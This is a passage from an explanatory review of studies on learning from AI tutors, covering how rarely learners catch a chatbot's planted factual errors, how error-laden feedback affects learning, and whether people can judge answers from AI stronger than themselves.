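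Requiring students to show they have learned something may also help. When researchers added an AI tutor to a mathematics platform for American middle schools, students improved significantly on practised material only if they had to get three questions right in a row before moving on. A later test found no significant overall improvement. Most follow-up tests in the review came within about a week, and Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether gains last longer.

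### Who notices a tutor's mistakes

To measure whether learners can judge a teacher, Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, planted specific factual errors in the answers of a chatbot for introductory statistics. The 177 participants could consult a textbook and the internet, and were paid a small amount for correctly using a button to report problems.

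People learning from a chatbot that made errors had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a news release from Tiffany Li's university. Some may have noticed errors without reporting them. People who encountered the errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for people whose chatbot made none. Assignment to the groups was not fully random, but the difference is large.

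Such a learner is a very weak filter. Suppose a tutor is right 90% of the time, and the learner rejects 15% of its wrong answers and none of its right ones. Of the answers the learner accepts, 91.4% are right, hardly more than the 90% without any checking.

Many participants checked an answer only when it conflicted with something they already believed. Beginners have few beliefs for an answer to conflict with, so this method works worst for the people who need it most. Participants who trusted the chatbot less caught more errors, while non-native English speakers and people with little chatbot experience reported fewer. The chatbot's errors lowered practice scores most among women and among people who knew little about statistics.

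People can do much better when they can check the answer themselves. In *When the robotic maths tutor is wrong*, 77 primary school pupils worked on mathematics with a robot that used ChatGPT, and most could tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

An error that a learner notices may do no harm. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 people to mathematics feedback that was always right, wrong half of the time or always wrong, or to no feedback. The always-right and always-wrong groups both learned significantly more than the group with no feedback. The always-wrong feedback confused people and made them spend longer on the problems, and Steinbach and colleagues suspect that they learned by working out what was wrong with it. The group whose feedback was wrong half of the time showed no significant gain. Errors may be harder to notice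 when a teacher is sometimes right, but the experiment doesn't establish that this was the reason.

Changes to a chatbot can help people judge its answers. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), shorter answers made faulty logic easier to detect, but didn't lead people to consult other sources more often. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, people adopted fewer of its wrong answers, with mixed effects on what they learned. A constant warning doesn't show which answers are wrong, so it may also have put people off right ones. In the terms used for models, lowering $f_W$ is only useful if $f_R$ stays high.

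These experiments test how well people judge a tutor using what they already know, so they don't establish that learning from an AI makes people better at judging it. Steinbach and colleagues found that people who already knew more mathematics were better at recognising wrong feedback, so knowledge gained from a good teacher might have the same effect. In another study that Walker and colleagues review, students who were better at prompting a chatbot and checking its answers learned more from it, but this doesn't show how people acquire those skills.

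The chess and Go studies also did not test whether learning from an AI makes people better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. People need this skill to rate answers from models stronger than themselves. The grandmasters could explain why AlphaZero's moves were strong after seeing them, but nobody showed them plausible bad moves attributed to AlphaZero to see whether they would object. A proper test would show people a mix of right and wrong answers to new problems, before and after they learn from the AI, and count how many of each they accept.
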